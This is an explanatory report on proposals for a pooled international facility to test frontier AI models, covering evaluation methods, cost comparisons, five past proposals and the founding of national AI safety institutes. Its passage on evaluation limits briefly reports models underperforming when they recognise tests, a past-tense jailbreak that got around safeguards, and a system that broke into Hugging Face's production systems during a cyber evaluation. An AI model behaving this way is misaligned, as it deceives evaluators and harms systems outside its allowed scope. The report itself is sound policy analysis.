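# Proposals for a Jointly Funded International Facility to Test Frontier AI Models

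## What is a pooled international testing facility, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A pooled international testing facility would be a centre that several states jointly fund and run to test the most capable AI models, and whose results they all rely on. No such centre existed in October 2026, and there was no public sign of talks to found one. Governments that test AI models do so through their own bodies, some of which compare methods. Supporters of pooling point out that a company can build a model in one country and sell it in most others, so many governments end up with the same questions about the same product. The main doubt is whether anyone can yet test such models well enough for ten or twenty states to rely on a single set of results.

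### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform many kinds of task, from writing text to operating a computer. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) noted that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available, so a testing body would have new models to test with each generation.

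The core of such a model is a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights using huge amounts of data rather than writing the model's abilities by hand, so they then have to find out what the model can do. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and few countries have companies that do it. Of the "notable" AI models of 2024, a wider class than frontier models, 64.5 per cent came from the United States and 24.2 per cent from China.

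An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or programs act as adversaries to find weaknesses. Governments care most about dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause mass harm, such as the ability to give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

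Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack for someone with little skill. Its testers first choose tasks that resemble a real attack, such as breaking into practice networks of known difficulty. They then try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation, by varying the instructions, supplying software tools, and giving the model more time and computing power. If they do this carelessly, they will underestimate the model and be falsely reassured. They score repeated runs, estimate the uncertainty, and read the transcripts, because a model may have failed only because the practice network was broken, or succeeded through a loophole that no real target would have. Finally, they interpret the results, for example by judging what a model's success on six out of ten practice networks means for the security of a hospital or a power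 grid.

The International Network, a group of ten national and EU testing bodies, was founded in 2024 and discussed evaluation practice in San Diego in 2025. According to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), members agreed that an evaluation needs a clear objective, elicitation that fits the objective, quality checks and uncertainty estimates. They left open whether evaluators should work from a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability would lead to real-world harm.

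How much testers can learn also depends on the access the developer gives them. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs, usually through an online interface to the developer's own machines. That is enough for benchmarks and much red-teaming. White-box access also lets testers examine the model's internal workings. They can study which internal patterns go with which behaviour, or retrain the model briefly to see whether a hidden ability surfaces. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, has listed as an open question whether such retraining reliably exposes a model that underperforms. Bengio and colleagues also judge current techniques for explaining models' outputs unreliable, so white-box access can provide more evidence but not certainty. It also carries a greater risk of theft, though Ho and colleagues point out that even with black-box access, someone can use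 a model's outputs to build an imitation.

### What makes a facility pooled

A pooled international testing facility is one that its member states jointly fund and control. Together, they appoint its leadership, set its programme and decide who sees the findings. The facility has its own staff and computing power, so it runs tests itself instead of collecting reports from others. Its members agree to rely on these tests instead of repeating them.

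A pooled facility has shared funding and control, its own staff and computers, and members who commit to accepting its results. If one state pays for it and runs it, the centre is a national institute with foreign customers. Without staff and computers, it is a secretariat. If no member commits to accepting its results, the developer of a model on sale in ten states faces eleven tests instead of ten. The commitment covers only the measurement, so two members could rely on the same finding and still disagree about whether to allow the model on their markets.

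An inspectorate differs from a testing facility in that it checks whether others are following rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual example, checks whether states keep the promises they made in nuclear agreements. Ho and colleagues sketch an AI counterpart that would set standards and might monitor compliance, with the more intrusive options including detecting and inspecting large data centres. Such a body needs a rule to enforce and a right of entry, which the inspected party may resent. A testing facility can measure a model without either, though an inspectorate could well use the facility's measurements.

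Members of a network of national institutes, such as the International Network, develop common methods by comparing techniques and writing guidance together. Each member keeps its own budget, testers and arrangements with developers, and reaches its own conclusions. Common methods may make one member's results easier for another to trust, but they do not oblige anyone to rely on those results.

A joint laboratory that builds models would have its own products to defend. Ho and colleagues describe such a laboratory, a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or acquire advanced systems and spread access to them, but warn that it could spread dangerous technology along with the benefits. Their proposal most similar to a testing facility is the "AI Safety Project", modelled on large scientific collaborations such as the particle-physics laboratory CERN. It would have computing power, engineers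 and access to companies' models, and its research could include evaluating dangerous capabilities. However, states would not commit to accepting its findings about a particular model. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts forty-nine proposals for new bodies into seven institutional models, including enforcement and joint research. Shared testing is not one of the seven, which suggests that the idea had received little separate attention.

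### The case for pooling

The most visible complaint is that countries duplicate each other's tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions with institutes or similar bodies that test AI models, and argues that standard evaluations with little regional variation would cut companies' costs of operating across borders. Running the same cyber tasks in the same language repeatedly is wasteful, but some testing that looks like duplication is worth keeping. For example, a model's safeguards may hold in English and fail in Swahili, so testing in both languages is useful.

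Skilled testers are also hard to find. Ho and colleagues called safety talent "very scarce" in 2023, and the International Network's members still listed staff, money and time among the limits that force them to choose what to test. A credible biological evaluation needs one person with laboratory expertise and another who can get the best performance out of a model, and both would probably need security clearance. Ten small teams will struggle to hire such people. One large team might succeed, but it would recruit partly from national institutes and the developers' own safety staff, a drawback that Ho and colleagues raise about their proposed AI Safety Project.

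Some states have no access at all. For the most part, only developers know how their models performed in internal tests and what went wrong in training. The United States has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. A country that hosts no frontier developer and makes up a small share of the market has little leverage to obtain similar arrangements. As a member of a pooled facility, it would at least share in the findings and have a vote on what to test.

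The remaining argument for a pooled facility is that its findings would be harder to dismiss, because no single government or company would control it. A developer that tests its own model has a commercial interest in the result. A government may also have a stake, since, as Bengio and colleagues observe, states increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important and may fear that safety measures will slow them down. How much more credible a pooled facility would be depends on its voting rules and on who supplies its staff, which joint ownership alone does not settle.

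### A worked example

This example uses invented round numbers to illustrate the savings. One model is about to go on sale in ten countries. A full national test takes 100 staff-weeks, including 60 to build the tasks and the test environment. It also takes 400 hours from specialists such as virologists and intrusion experts, including 250 hours to build tasks. For each test, the developer must make one access arrangement and provide 150 hours of its engineers' time.

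The pooled test is twice as thorough, so its central team needs double those amounts of labour. Each member then spends 10 staff-weeks and 20 specialist hours reading the results and checking the model in the member's own language and circumstances. Each member's questions also take up 10 hours of the developer's time. The middle column shows a cheaper alternative, in which the ten institutes build one set of tasks together but continue to test separately.

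| | Ten separate tests | Ten tests, shared tasks | One pooled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-weeks | 1,000 | 460 | 300 |
| Specialist hours | 4,000 | 1,750 | 1,000 |
| Access arrangements | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Developer's engineer hours | 1,500 | 1,500 | 400 |

Pooling saves 700 staff-weeks, but a network could save 540 of them by sharing tasks, without any new institution. With a network, however, the developer would still deal with ten sets of testers and face ten chances of a leak, on these assumptions. The practical case for a facility over a better network therefore depends heavily on access.

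The totals also assume that all ten states would otherwise have run a full test. If only two would have done so, separate testing would take 200 staff-weeks and the pooled test would take 300. The other eight states would get evidence they would otherwise lack, which may be worth the extra money but should not be counted as a saving.

### One test, one error

Evaluation methods are still immature, and pooling makes their flaws more consequential. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what a model will do in use. Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, for example because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the answer by a shortcut. Scores can also hide important differences. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to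 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate everything; putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around some safeguards. The most awkward problem for a testing body is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability when evaluated.

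*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The International Network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), covers automated evaluations but not how to build them or interpret their results. It also leaves out red-teaming of safeguards and the particular problems of testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. A pooled facility would need settled answers on nearly all of these issues before its members could sensibly stop testing for themselves.

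Running the tests safely is also difficult. In the summer of 2026, a system using OpenAI's models got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* adds that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. One well-built site may be easier to secure than ten, but it would house the most hazardous tests and every member's secret test questions. The questions need to stay secret because a model that has seen them in training can recall the answers. NIST started a programme in 2026 that withholds its test data from models for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A leak from a pooled facility would spoil the test for all members.

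A second calculation illustrates what members would lose by giving up separate tests. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability that any single test misses 20 times in 100, and half of those misses have a cause that affects every test, such as a model that recognises tests and hides the capability. Ten separate tests would all miss it about 10 times in 100, half the rate of one shared test. More tests would not lower that rate further, because the common cause would remain. Separate tests also bring more false alarms. If each wrongly flags a harmless model 5 times in 100, at least one of the ten will do so about 40 times in 100.

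Two independent teams, on the same assumptions, miss the capability about 11 times in 100, which is nearly as good as ten teams. A facility could therefore keep most of the protection by housing two teams that work separately, or by having one national institute continue to test alongside it. But this estimate assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent, and two teams that use the same tasks and elicitation methods will tend to make the same mistakes. The national institutes are now working towards common methods.

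## Who has proposed such a facility, and what did they propose?

Five proposals from 2023 and 2024 come close to a pooled testing facility, but each lacks some part of one. The Tony Blair Institute wanted Britain to set up a laboratory that others would join. A group of academics wanted to bring order to the small field of private testers. Most of the other proposals were for a research centre where testing would be one of several activities.

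### A British laboratory that other countries could join

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, published the earliest of the five proposals in June 2023. It proposed that the UK build a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test advanced AI systems and develop ways to control them. Some of the money would come from closing the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre that the think tank thought had fallen behind. Other countries could join, but the UK would start at once, without waiting for them to agree.

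Sentinel's own staff would do the testing. They would start with existing evaluations, work out which were worth running, and invent new ones. They would publish some evaluations and keep others secret. They would also make forecasts, and could help coordinate a slowdown if they thought superintelligent systems were likely within two years. A technical expert, perhaps the head of a leading company's laboratory, would run Sentinel with much more freedom than a normal public body allows.

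As a guide to cost, the think tank cited the budget of the London AI company DeepMind, which was about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google. It said that giving Sentinel too little money to matter globally would be worse than not funding it at all. Under the proposal, Britain would found and fund the laboratory. The think tank did not set contributions for countries that joined, but it promised that Britain would not charge them a premium or use membership as leverage in other negotiations. The UK and Switzerland had both experienced such leverage with the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe.

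Sentinel would at first get models through companies' pledges to hand over their code and other details. Handing these over could become a legal duty if enough countries supported the scheme. In return, companies might receive public data for training new models. The think tank also suggested that international legislation could require companies above a certain size to join, and that participating countries could require Sentinel's evaluations before their governments bought any model above a set level of capability.

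That purchasing rule is the closest any of the five comes to acceptance, since several governments would be relying on one laboratory's tests. It still falls well short, because it would cover only what governments buy for themselves, and it would require the company to take the test but leave the buyer free to ignore the result.

Ownership is a bigger problem, because the think tank offered joining countries shared knowledge and staff exchanges but no say in who ran Sentinel or what it tested. It also said openly that the laboratory would give the UK "a seat at the table" and help it compete. The think tank counted Google DeepMind's London headquarters as an advantage because of the talent the company attracts, but a foreign government might wonder how quickly a British laboratory would publish a damaging finding about a London company's model.

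On the other hand, one country can open a laboratory without a treaty, a budget formula or a vote. The think tank hoped that within five years Sentinel would become the "brain" of an international AI regulator comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would then enforce rules as well as measure models, and other countries would have even more reason to want a share in running it.

### Testing as part of a research project

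A month later, Ho and colleagues described an AI Safety Project that would be international from the start. They modelled it on CERN and ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor. Unlike CERN and ITER, it would not have to belong to governments, because much of the expertise is in companies and civil society. They expected the US and UK governments, leading developers and civil-society groups to start it, since views of AI risk vary so much around the world. Membership would have to widen later if other countries were to recognise its research.

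Ho and colleagues gave no budget or cost-sharing formula. They argued for joint funding because safety research is a public good: everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed, so each country is tempted to let others pay. The project would publish its safety findings. Members could jointly own any commercially useful inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries another reason to join.

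The project would get its models through agreements with developers. Most of its work would be on how to build and deploy AI systems that are more reliable and harder to misuse. The inspectorate that Ho and colleagues sketched, the Advanced AI Governance Organization, would instead run the evaluations that check compliance with standards. It might also certify places that meet them. Countries could then refuse AI from uncertified places, much as they close their airspace to flights from places that the International Civil Aviation Organization has not certified.

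This division leaves the researchers and computers in one institution and the authority in another. Ho and colleagues considered mergers, such as combining the Safety Project with a scientific panel or with a body that develops and distributes AI. Their examples did not include a merger with the standard-setter, which would have come closest to a pooled testing facility.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged that developers would be reluctant to give researchers access to their models, because the researchers might copy a model or learn how to reproduce it, and that such access might spread dangerous technology. They suggested limiting membership, dividing up sensitive information, controlling how researchers use each model and reviewing research internally. They also noted that much of the work needs only black-box access, and that researchers who study a model's internal workings may be able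 to use older, less sensitive models.

Older models are much more useful to a research project than to a testing facility. Scientists can learn a lot about how models work in general from last year's model, but a government that wants to know whether a new model is safe to release needs that model tested.

Ho and colleagues also worried about hiring safety researchers away from the companies, because such researchers may do their best work close to the most advanced systems. They proposed letting company researchers hold a second post or an advisory role at the project. That would be reasonable for research but awkward for testing, since a developer's employees would be helping to judge its model. Ho and colleagues were unsure whether the project would be the most effective way to make AI safer.

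### A consortium that certifies the testers

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (October 2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed an organisation that would do no testing itself. At the time, they could list only six outside organisations that tested frontier models for large-scale risks, though they did not claim the list was complete. They feared that developers free to choose their own testers would pick lenient ones, and that testers would crowd into the same topics. For example, half of the testers might study deception while none studied a model's ability to make long-term plans.

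Their consortium would bring developers and independent evaluators together and act as a go-between for governments. In the version they set out most fully, it would work as follows:

1. A developer that wants to train a large new model applies to the consortium.
2. The consortium classes the model as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by how much computing power the training will use. A fringe model is a powerful one that is no longer at the leading edge.
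3. The consortium assigns the tests to evaluators it has certified for particular risks, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and fixes the price.
4. Evaluators test and attack a frontier model repeatedly during training, looking for abilities nobody expected. A fringe model faces equally strict tests, but evaluators can use proven methods and need not search for surprises.
5. Each evaluator writes a report that recommends approving or rejecting the model.
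6. If an evaluator finds a new dangerous ability, the consortium warns other developers and evaluators, coordinates a response and updates its standards. The response could include several companies pausing work on similar models.

The fixed prices are meant to stop testers from competing on price and speed. They would also let the consortium pay more for neglected kinds of test. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recognised that price-fixing might need an exemption from US competition law. They also wanted to hide evaluators' identities from developers, so that evaluators would not lose future work for failing a model, but they doubted this was realistic in a field where most people know each other.

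They favoured using many testers because they thought it unlikely that one organisation could carry out reliable and complete evaluations while the science was so young, and they called diversity and redundancy the best protection available. This reasoning counts against a single laboratory. A pooled facility could address the problem by housing two independent teams, but its founders would have to plan for that from the beginning.

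Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not settle who would pay for the consortium. Developers could pay fees to evaluators, who would pass some of the money on to the consortium. Governments could subsidise the consortium, but might then threaten to cut the subsidy when they disliked a decision. The consortium could also use CERN's system of national contributions, or mix public and private money. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also left membership open, but suggested that developers might belong to the consortium without taking part in its decisions, because developers have an obvious interest in the results.

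The consortium could not bind states, but a government could give its work legal force by requiring one or more certified evaluators to test a model before release. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compared this to a company that inspects farms and certifies organic food under several countries' rules. If one country lets in falsely labelled food, others can still keep it out. AI is harder to regulate this way, because a dangerous model released in one country can cause harm in another that has banned it. They concluded that the scheme would work only if a very large number of countries took part.

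They also expected resistance from developers. By their account, researchers at Google DeepMind had suggested that companies' own teams are best placed to evaluate capabilities, because unreleased systems contain new and secret components that outsiders do not understand. Gruetzemacher and colleagues replied that nuclear inspectors already examine sensitive and unfamiliar technology in heavily protected sites. This precedent is good evidence that outsiders can do such work, but weaker evidence that AI companies will let them, since nuclear inspectors enter under agreements that governments have signed.

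### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

European countries founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost of research that none could afford alone. People now use its name for almost any large international AI project, so the proposals are easy to confuse.

Most plans called a "CERN for AI" are for an institution that would build models. A blueprint published in November 2025 by the Oxford Martin School, part of the University of Oxford, would have countries build advanced models together. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, put the cost of its version at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, or €10 billion to €12 billion a year. That is roughly ten times the budget that the Tony Blair Institute used as a guide for Sentinel. Most of the money in the Centre's plan would be for things other than testing, so its cost does not show that shared testing is unaffordable.

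Others use "CERN for AI" to mean a laboratory that studies AI safety without building frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute said Sentinel would loosely resemble a CERN for AI, although Sentinel was meant to understand the most capable models rather than produce better ones.

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, examined the safety-research version in 2024 as one option worth studying rather than a finished plan. Member states would fund and govern the organisation, as they do at CERN. It would have its own data centres and researchers, and it would need special access to companies' models and training data. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubted that such promises would mean much without firm regulation.

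For testing, the most attractive part of this idea is that an international organisation could run the same safety, bias and robustness tests on models from several companies, each of which knows its rivals' models much less well than its own. It could also produce shared benchmarks, auditing tools and data sets for detecting harmful bias, which companies have little reason to fund. As an intergovernmental body, it would have legal privileges and direct government funding, which Chatham House thought would make it less vulnerable to political pressure than a national laboratory.

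Supporters also hope the facility would attract people who would otherwise work for technology companies. Holger Hoos, a professor who has campaigned for a CERN for AI, has called it a "beacon" for talent. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK's AI Safety Institute, has argued that an international institution could do research in a controlled setting, free of the profit motive. But Chatham House warned that good researchers may not want to join an organisation that gets access to the best models late, or not at all, and that the facility would have to offer terms competitive with industry's.

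Chatham House listed several other hurdles:

- **Time and cost.** More than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked for a decade on CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider. An AI data centre can grow faster, because its owners can keep adding chips, but the chips were in short supply.
- **Distance from developers.** Safety researchers in a separate institution may understand new systems less well and notice dangers later than colleagues inside the companies.
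- **Capture.** Technology companies have more money and expertise than any public laboratory, and could come to dominate it. CERN's rule of one vote per member state offers some protection.
- **Security.** Researchers may need a copy of a model to design good tests for it, which could harm the developer's business and let the model spread before anyone has tested it properly.
- **Rivalry between states.** Most leading AI companies are in the United States or China, and Chatham House thought a new international body would be harder to found now than it was after the Second World War.

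A testing facility would avoid some of the cost, because it would not need a machine on the scale of the collider or the computing power to train frontier models. Security would be a greater concern than at a research centre, because the facility's work depends on the newest models.

Chatham House also pointed out that some risks appear only when someone puts a model to a particular use, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. A central laboratory could find that a model gives biased answers, but it could not determine how much harm those answers would do in a Brazilian bank or a Japanese hospital. National regulators would still have many uses to check, even if they accepted all of the laboratory's results.

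Chatham House concluded that a CERN for AI was a credible way to advance some kinds of safety research. It also warned that the organisation might be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary, and that bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization might be better models.

### A panel that reviews the evidence

Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, was more skeptical of the CERN model. He is a law professor who had also helped to write the consortium proposal. He agreed that countries should pool money for research into AI risks, but doubted that they would pool enough money or other resources to run a laboratory like CERN.

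Frazier wanted AI regulation to follow the same cycle as car safety in the United States, with research first and rules afterwards. Insurers and public authorities collect accident reports, which two organisations use to design crash tests. Regulators then update their rules based on the results, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests. At one of the two organisations, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists designs and runs the tests.

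The crash-test example is encouraging for anyone who wants a small expert laboratory that many authorities trust. But unlike a car, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, and AI models change much more from one generation to the next than cars do from year to year. The crash testers also had decades to earn their reputation.

Frazier thought that AI risk research needed an international institution because no single country had enough computing power, data and experts, or enough independence from its own industry. His example was the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give American researchers shared computing power. The official task force asked for $2.6 billion, which would have served only about 19,000 users. The plan also aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI, which Frazier thought would make risk research a lower priority. National projects can also lose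 political support, as happened in physics in 1992, when the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding a giant American collider while CERN was working on a similar machine at roughly an eighth of the cost.

Even so, Frazier concluded that a CERN for AI was unlikely to work. CERN's founders were a small group of neighbouring European countries with similar aims. They agreed to keep the laboratory out of military work, and particle physics had little commercial value. Several later closed their own physics laboratories and moved the money and staff to CERN. Governments see AI as a source of military strength and wealth, so they are much less willing to share it. Frazier pointed out that even close allies struggle to share research, since US law kept Japanese citizens out of sensitive research funded by the US government.

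He was also unsure whether such a laboratory would only evaluate models that companies submitted or also develop ways to make them safer. Each extra task could make some members less willing to take part. This supports a facility that only tests models, because its founders would have less to agree on.

Frazier thought a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was more realistic. The IPCC reviews published research instead of doing its own. Its authors write reports, and outside experts and governments comment on them over several rounds. An AI version would bring experts together regularly to agree on what the latest research shows about the risks. It would need much less money than a laboratory and no special access to models.

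A review panel would also be much less use to a government that has to decide about a particular model, because it can only assess tests that somebody else has run. The IPCC takes six or seven years over each round of reports. Frazier wanted an AI panel to work much faster, but a company may release several new models in a single year. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, already reviews the evidence on AI risks in a broadly similar way.

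The IPCC's funding is another weakness. About twenty-five countries fund it voluntarily, and in 2017 the United States withdrew $2 million, nearly half of the panel's yearly running costs. Frazier wanted an AI body to have larger and steadier contributions from governments and other supporters.

Frazier expected states to be more likely to act on the facility's findings if they took part in its work, as he believed had happened with the IPCC. Governments received a role in the IPCC because American officials were reluctant to leave climate assessments to a body made up mainly of scientists. This approach would be hard to copy at a testing facility. Ho and colleagues describe how government representatives and scientists approve key IPCC documents line by line. If they did that with a test report, the model's home government could dispute every sentence while the developer waited to release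 the model.

### Calls to share laboratories

Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy proposed a joint international laboratory, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In October 2026, LaForge and Orr urged middle powers (countries with some influence but much less power than the United States or China) to share technical testing facilities.

Sharing a building and computers would help countries that could not afford their own. But each government could still bring its own testers and questions, so the governments would need a separate agreement to rely on one set of results.

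### What each proposal lacks

The table shows which of the four parts of a pooled testing facility each of the five more detailed proposals includes: joint funding, joint control, its own staff and computers, and acceptance.

| Proposal | Who runs it | Who pays | How it gets models | Are states bound by results? | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | The UK, under a technical director | The UK; other countries' shares not set | Company pledges, perhaps law later | No, though governments could require its tests before buying | Joint funding, joint control and acceptance |
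| AI Safety Project | Governments, developers and civil society | Joint contributions, with no formula | Agreements with developers | No | Acceptance; joint control by states is optional |
| Evaluation consortium | Developers and independent evaluators | Undecided | Developers apply before training | No, though governments could make its tests compulsory | Joint state control, its own testers and acceptance; joint state funding is only one option |
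| CERN for AI, safety-research version | Member states | Member states | Company promises, preferably backed by regulation | No | Acceptance |
| International risk research body | Governments and experts, probably as a review panel | Governments and other supporters | A review panel would not need them | No | Acceptance; as a panel, also its own testers and computers |

None of the five proposals includes a promise by countries to accept the facility's results. That is understandable for most of them, which are for research centres. Countries can use research without promising anything in advance, but a testing facility needs such a promise.

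The Chatham House version comes closest to such a facility, lacking only an agreement among members to accept its test results. The Tony Blair Institute's purchasing rule suggests a modest first step toward one. Members of a joint laboratory could agree that none of their governments would buy a frontier model until the laboratory had tested it, and that they would not repeat those tests. Each government could still decide which models to buy, and its rules for private companies would not change.

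## Why did governments set up national institutes instead?

In the autumn of 2023, the United Kingdom and the United States each announced a national institute to test frontier models. A year later, they and eight other members formed the International Network. None of these governments appears to have published a comparison between a national institute and a pooled facility, so their reasons have to be inferred from what ministers said and from the order of events. British ministers stressed speed and access to secret information. These reasons help explain why the first institute was national, but not why other governments then built their own instead of asking to join it.

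### What London wanted at first

The British government's early ideas were more international than the institute it set up. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, visited Washington in June 2023. *Sunak Meets with Biden*, a preview of the trip from the Wilson Center, a think tank, said he would propose an AI summit in London, a global watchdog similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and an international research body under CERN. IBTimes UK reported during the visit that he was pitching for a future global AI regulator based in London.

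Neither the watchdog nor the regulator would have been a testing facility, and the preview did not mention testing as a task of the research body. Its author was writing before the talks, so the preview is evidence only of what Sunak meant to raise. She expected Washington to receive the proposals warmly. Of the three, only the summit took place.

A few days after the visit, Sunak's plan was still international in reach, but the people doing the work would be British. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) promised the summit again but didn't mention the watchdog or the research body. He spoke instead about a British taskforce of experts, which he and his technology secretary had announced in April, and said he wanted the UK to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

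Ian Hogarth, the technology investor chosen to chair the taskforce, had recently argued for a much bolder international institution, one that would build AI rather than test other people's models. In an April 2023 essay in the Financial Times, reposted by the website Today in the Markets, he imagined an "Island", a sealed and heavily guarded site where experts could try to build "God-like" AI while all other attempts were illegal. He cited CERN as a precedent and said he would support a practical plan to turn the leading AI companies into a "Cern-like organisation", though he thought this would take an unusual degree of political will. Two months later he accepted the national post, which the UK government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023). There seems to be no public account of whether he argued for an international body once he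 was working for ministers.

By September the government wanted to make the taskforce permanent. Dowden (2023) said in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly* that it should become a lasting institution "with an international offer", but he did not say what the offer was. In early October, Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit* reported, citing the Guardian, that Sunak's advisers had been to China, the EU and the United States and were promoting the taskforce for a global role. A draft agenda for the summit mentioned an "AI Safety Institute" that would help national security agencies evaluate frontier models. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, wrote on 3 October that the event was not about setting up a new international institution.

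London had therefore ruled out a new international body, at least for the summit, four weeks before Washington announced its own institute.

### Two institutes within a week

Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from his technology secretary to a parliamentary committee (Donelan, 2023). On 1 November, the first day of the summit at Bletchley Park, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the United States would create one too. It would be part of NIST, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*.

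Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) treated this as a rebuff. Raimondo told the summit that countries had to find global solutions together, but also that "we will compete as nations". Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on American AI policy away from the conference, where it would get more press attention. Anand Menon, who runs a British think tank, called the timing of the American announcements "insensitive", because Sunak was trying to show that Britain was leading.

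Officials on both sides gave Bloomberg a different account. A British official said that Washington had told London about its institute months earlier and had planned to announce it at the summit. Sunak said he welcomed it. If the official was right, Clifford may already have known about the American plan when he ruled out a new international institution, and it may have been one of his reasons. He may equally have ruled it out because it was obvious by October that nobody could negotiate one in four weeks. No one involved has publicly linked the two decisions. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that Washington blocked an international testing centre, because London had not publicly proposed one.

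The American institute limited what the British one could become, because a partner with its own institute has much less need for a hub in another country. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* still called the British institute a "global hub based in the UK" and named the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind among its partners.

Leaders of ten countries and the EU also agreed at Bletchley Park on how to divide up testing. Under the terms in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), each government would make sure that outsiders tested the frontier models developed in its country, under its own laws. Governments planned to invest in their own testing staff and to work towards shared methods, with shared standards to follow "in due course". They also planned to share results with countries where a developer would release the model, if they could do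 so safely.

This arrangement was another way to avoid duplicate tests, because governments don't need a common laboratory if one of them tests each model and shares the results. But the others depend on that government to be strict with its own companies and to share bad results. Since most frontier developers are American, most of the testing would have fallen to the United States, and a country with no developer would have received whatever the US government thought was safe to share. The leaders also said that governments remain responsible for protecting citizens wherever a model is in use. That left each government free to test a model again, so none had promised to accept another's results.

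Only some of the leaders at the summit agreed to this. China signed the summit's general declaration but is not on the official list of governments behind the testing statement, although the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, wrote that China had joined the commitment on testing before release. In the month the British and American institutes began, Carnegie was already describing them as the first two in a planned "global network of centers".

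The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) announced that the taskforce would immediately become the institute, with its researchers as the first staff and Hogarth still as chair. The institute would test models, do research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It would not regulate, declare any model safe or decide whether a company could release one. Ministers expected the countries at the summit to keep cooperating as an "informal network", beginning with the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*. The paper does not discuss a jointly owned laboratory.

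### From two institutes to a network

Other governments soon copied the model. By May 2024 Japan and Singapore had institutes and the EU had set up an AI office with a safety unit, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The institutes also began making bilateral agreements. In April, for example, the EU's AI office and the American institute agreed to develop evaluation tools together.

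On 21 May 2024, at the next summit in Seoul, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley Park signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The UK government said the signatories would launch an international network of publicly backed institutes to speed up the science of AI safety. Leaders were already assuming that these institutes would be national. In the main summit declaration, published by the UK government, they supported efforts to "create or expand" institutes and promised to encourage cooperation by "nurturing networks" between them.

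The Network held its founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but were not separate members, while Kenya joined without having signed it.

Around the time of the meeting, governments and a private foundation pledged more than $11 million for research into the risks of AI-generated content, such as faked images, but not for a common budget. The Network's members gained a regular forum, a shared list of technical priorities and a way to organise joint tests. They did not create a laboratory or a permanent secretariat, give the Network any power to demand a model from a developer, or promise to rely on each other's results.

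In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The British body had already changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute that February, according to a note in Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. The American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so all three had dropped "safety" from their names. The Network's new name fairly describes a group that compares methods of measurement, but a coordinator has no more authority over the members than a chair did.

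### How well the possible reasons fit

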